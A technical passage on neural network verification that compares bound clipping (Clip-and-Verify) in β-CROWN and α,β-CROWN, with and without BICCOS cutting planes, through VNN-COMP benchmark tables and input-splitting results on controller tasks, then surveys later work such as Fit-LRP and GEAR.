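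On two benchmarks with larger networks, cifar100 and tinyimagenet, selecting 20 neurons per layer was also faster than selecting 10 or all of them. On cifar100, the average time was 24.3 seconds with 20 neurons and 36.5 seconds with all of them, even though tightening all of them reduced the number of subproblems from 640 to 521. Choosing the 20 neurons at random instead of by score took 29.1 seconds, which was slower but still faster than tightening every neuron.

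### Results with ReLU splits

Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN with and without clipping on the same hardware, including an RTX 5090 GPU, so their results are a more direct test of tightening hidden bounds after splits than the comparisons between different verifiers. The benchmarks come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each cell gives the result without clipping, then the result with clipping.

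| Benchmark | Properties proved | Average subproblems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20; 22 | 30,950; 20,191 | 29.4 s; 28.2 s |
| cifar10-resnet | 60; 63 | 2,106; 478 | 9.2 s; 6.1 s |
| cifar100 | 119; 126 | 1,536; 153 | 8.2 s; 6.6 s |
| tinyimagenet | 135; 140 | 831; 188 | 8.7 s; 9.5 s |

According to Zhou and colleagues, any verifier could prove at most 29, 72, 168 and 157 properties on these benchmarks. β-CROWN therefore left 9, 12, 49 and 22 of these unproved, and clipping reduced these numbers by a seventh to a quarter.

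The averages include only properties that the method proved, so timeouts don't inflate them as they did in the earlier benchmarks. But the version with clipping proved more properties, and the extra ones probably needed larger trees than most, so the table may understate how much clipping reduces the work on a given property. The extra properties could also explain why the average time rose on tinyimagenet.

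A second set of tests used seven smaller networks with 200 images each:

| Network | Images verified | Average subproblems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0%; 74.0% | 2,713; 2,396 | 4.28 s; 3.33 s |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%; 45.5% | 12,621; 1,037 | 5.26 s; 1.35 s |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5%; 46.5% | 2,066; 299 | 1.25 s; 0.62 s |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 42.0%; 43.0% | 6,109; 4,462 | 4.00 s; 4.24 s |
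| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0%; 51.0% | 482; 150 | 1.05 s; 0.84 s |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 47.0%; 49.0% | 7,256; 4,951 | 8.25 s; 7.54 s |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 55.0%; 56.5% | 1,777; 650 | 2.91 s; 0.82 s |

(For CNN-A-Mix without clipping, this table has 4.00 seconds where the neuron-selection experiment has 4.20.)

On three of the seven networks, the verifier handled the same number of images with and without clipping, and probably mostly the same ones, so these networks give the fairest comparisons of speed. On CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, clipping cut the average number of subproblems by 92 percent and the average time by 74 percent. By the break-even rule, the tree shrank by a factor of 12 while the time per subproblem roughly tripled. A few hard images can dominate these averages, so clipping may have helped much less on a typical image.

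The method also helped on a vision transformer, which contains operations other than ReLUs. Clipping raised the share of verified properties from 59 to 61 percent, and it cut the average time from 22 to 11 seconds and the average number of subproblems from 150 to 85.

None of these tests uses relaxed clipping alone with ReLU splits, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from shrinking the input box and how much from complete clipping of the selected neurons. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that relaxed clipping can become less effective as the number of inputs grows, and images have thousands of inputs. Complete clipping is limited by memory use, which grows with the product of the number of subproblems in a batch, the number of neurons in the largest layer, and the number of inequalities.

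### Combining clipping with BICCOS

BICCOS is a companion method in α,β-CROWN that learns from closed subproblems. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, give each unstable neuron i an indicator s_i, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose the verifier closes the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so

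s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1.

In general, if the closed subproblem has a set P of active neurons and a set N of inactive ones, the inequality is

Σ_{i in P} s_i − Σ_{i in N} s_i ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. Such an inequality is known as a cutting plane, or cut. It rules out the same phase combination as one of Marabou's or NeuralSAT's conflict clauses, but the verifier can use it sooner. In the relaxed problem, the indicators can take any value between 0 and 1, so a cut can raise the output bound before the verifier has split any of its neurons. The verifier includes the cuts in linear bound propagation with additional multipliers, and all subproblems share them.

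As with conflict clauses, shorter cuts prune more. BICCOS therefore estimates how much each split contributed to closing the subproblem, drops the splits with little influence and checks that the rest still suffice. It also grows several shallow search trees before the main search to collect cuts early. Davis and Wu shorten the cuts further with their list of forced phases. If one phase in a cut follows from the others, they remove it. If the list shows that two phases in a cut contradict each other, they keep only those two.

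BICCOS tightens the output bound and clipping tightens the hidden bounds, so a verifier can use both. Adding clipping to BICCOS had these effects:

| Benchmark | Properties proved | Average subproblems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 25; 27 | 12,730; 14,033 | 31.7 s; 46.5 s |
| cifar10-resnet | 63; 64 | 5,429; 2,643 | 16.7 s; 11.8 s |
| cifar100 | 121; 131 | 770; 122 | 8.8 s; 8.2 s |
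| tinyimagenet | 138; 144 | 498; 118 | 9.7 s; 10.5 s |

The combination proved the most properties on all four benchmarks. On the two with the largest networks, clipping alone proved more properties than BICCOS alone, with 126 against 121 on cifar100 and 140 against 138 on tinyimagenet. On oval22, BICCOS alone proved 25 and clipping alone proved 22.

On the seven smaller networks, adding clipping to BICCOS increased the share of verified images by at most one percentage point, or two images, and four of the networks showed no gain. Most of them had little room for improvement. On MNIST CNN-A-Adv, for example, BICCOS had already verified 76 percent of the images, and no verifier could have exceeded 76.5 percent. The combination also needed slightly more subproblems than BICCOS alone on CNN-A-Mix-4, and more time on CNN-B-Adv-4.

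### The 96 percent reduction comes from input splitting

Zhou and colleagues' most striking result, a 96 percent reduction in subproblems, comes from searches that split the input box instead of ReLUs. In these searches, the inequality comes instead from the linear lower bound on the output f. Suppose bounding a box gives f(x) ≥ a·x + c, but the right-hand side is negative somewhere in the box. The inputs with a·x + c > 0 are already proved, so the box's two children only have to cover those with a·x + c ≤ 0.

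On lsnc, a benchmark of neural network controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million. The time fell by only 27 percent, from 115 to 84 seconds, and the verifier proved the same 40 properties. On the nn4sys benchmark, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 52 percent but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping cut the time to 1,194 seconds. The largest practical gain was on two tasks about the stability of a simulated drone's controller. α,β-CROWN couldn't finish either task in three days without clipping, but with complete clipping it finished one in about 22 hours and the other in about 29.

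These problems have far fewer inputs than an image, so one inequality can remove a large share of the box. The 96 percent figure therefore doesn't show how much clipping can help after a ReLU split in an image classifier.

### Later tests and successors

Work published since then hasn't independently tested clipping with ReLU splits. α,β-CROWN placed first in the 2026 competition, but its developers mention β-CROWN and BICCOS, not Clip-and-Verify, in the description reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The ranking is therefore not evidence for clipping in particular.

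Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2027, under review) used Clip-and-Verify as a baseline in *Fit-LRP*, on control problems whose input regions are polytopes (flat-sided shapes) rather than boxes. Their verifiers split the input. They kept the clipping of hidden neurons but replaced coordinate ascent on the final output bound with an exact linear program, which cut the number of branches by 71, 45 and 23 percent on three systems. One system's hardest region has 11 slanted sides. There, the original output bound was 1.5 times looser than the exact one, and the change reduced the number of branches from 36,372 to 1,890. This supports the concern that coordinate ascent loses accuracy as inequalities accumulate.

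Yarbrough and colleagues also tested a simple search without clipping, which runs a new propagation pass on every box and solves the exact linear program for the output. It needed even fewer branches on the two larger systems (38,356 against 366,869 on one of them). The two programs differ in too many ways to attribute this to the new propagation passes, but the result shows that clipping the hidden layers wasn't necessary to get a small tree on these problems.

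Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) reuse both clipping algorithms in *GEAR*, a solver for general nonlinear optimisation. They report that coordinate-wise updates work well for the few constraints typical of verification but are slow with many, so they use gradient steps instead. After clipping each box, GEAR also runs a new propagation pass on it, using the tighter intervals to compute new linear functions. This recovers some of the accuracy that Clip-and-Verify loses by keeping the linear functions from the root.
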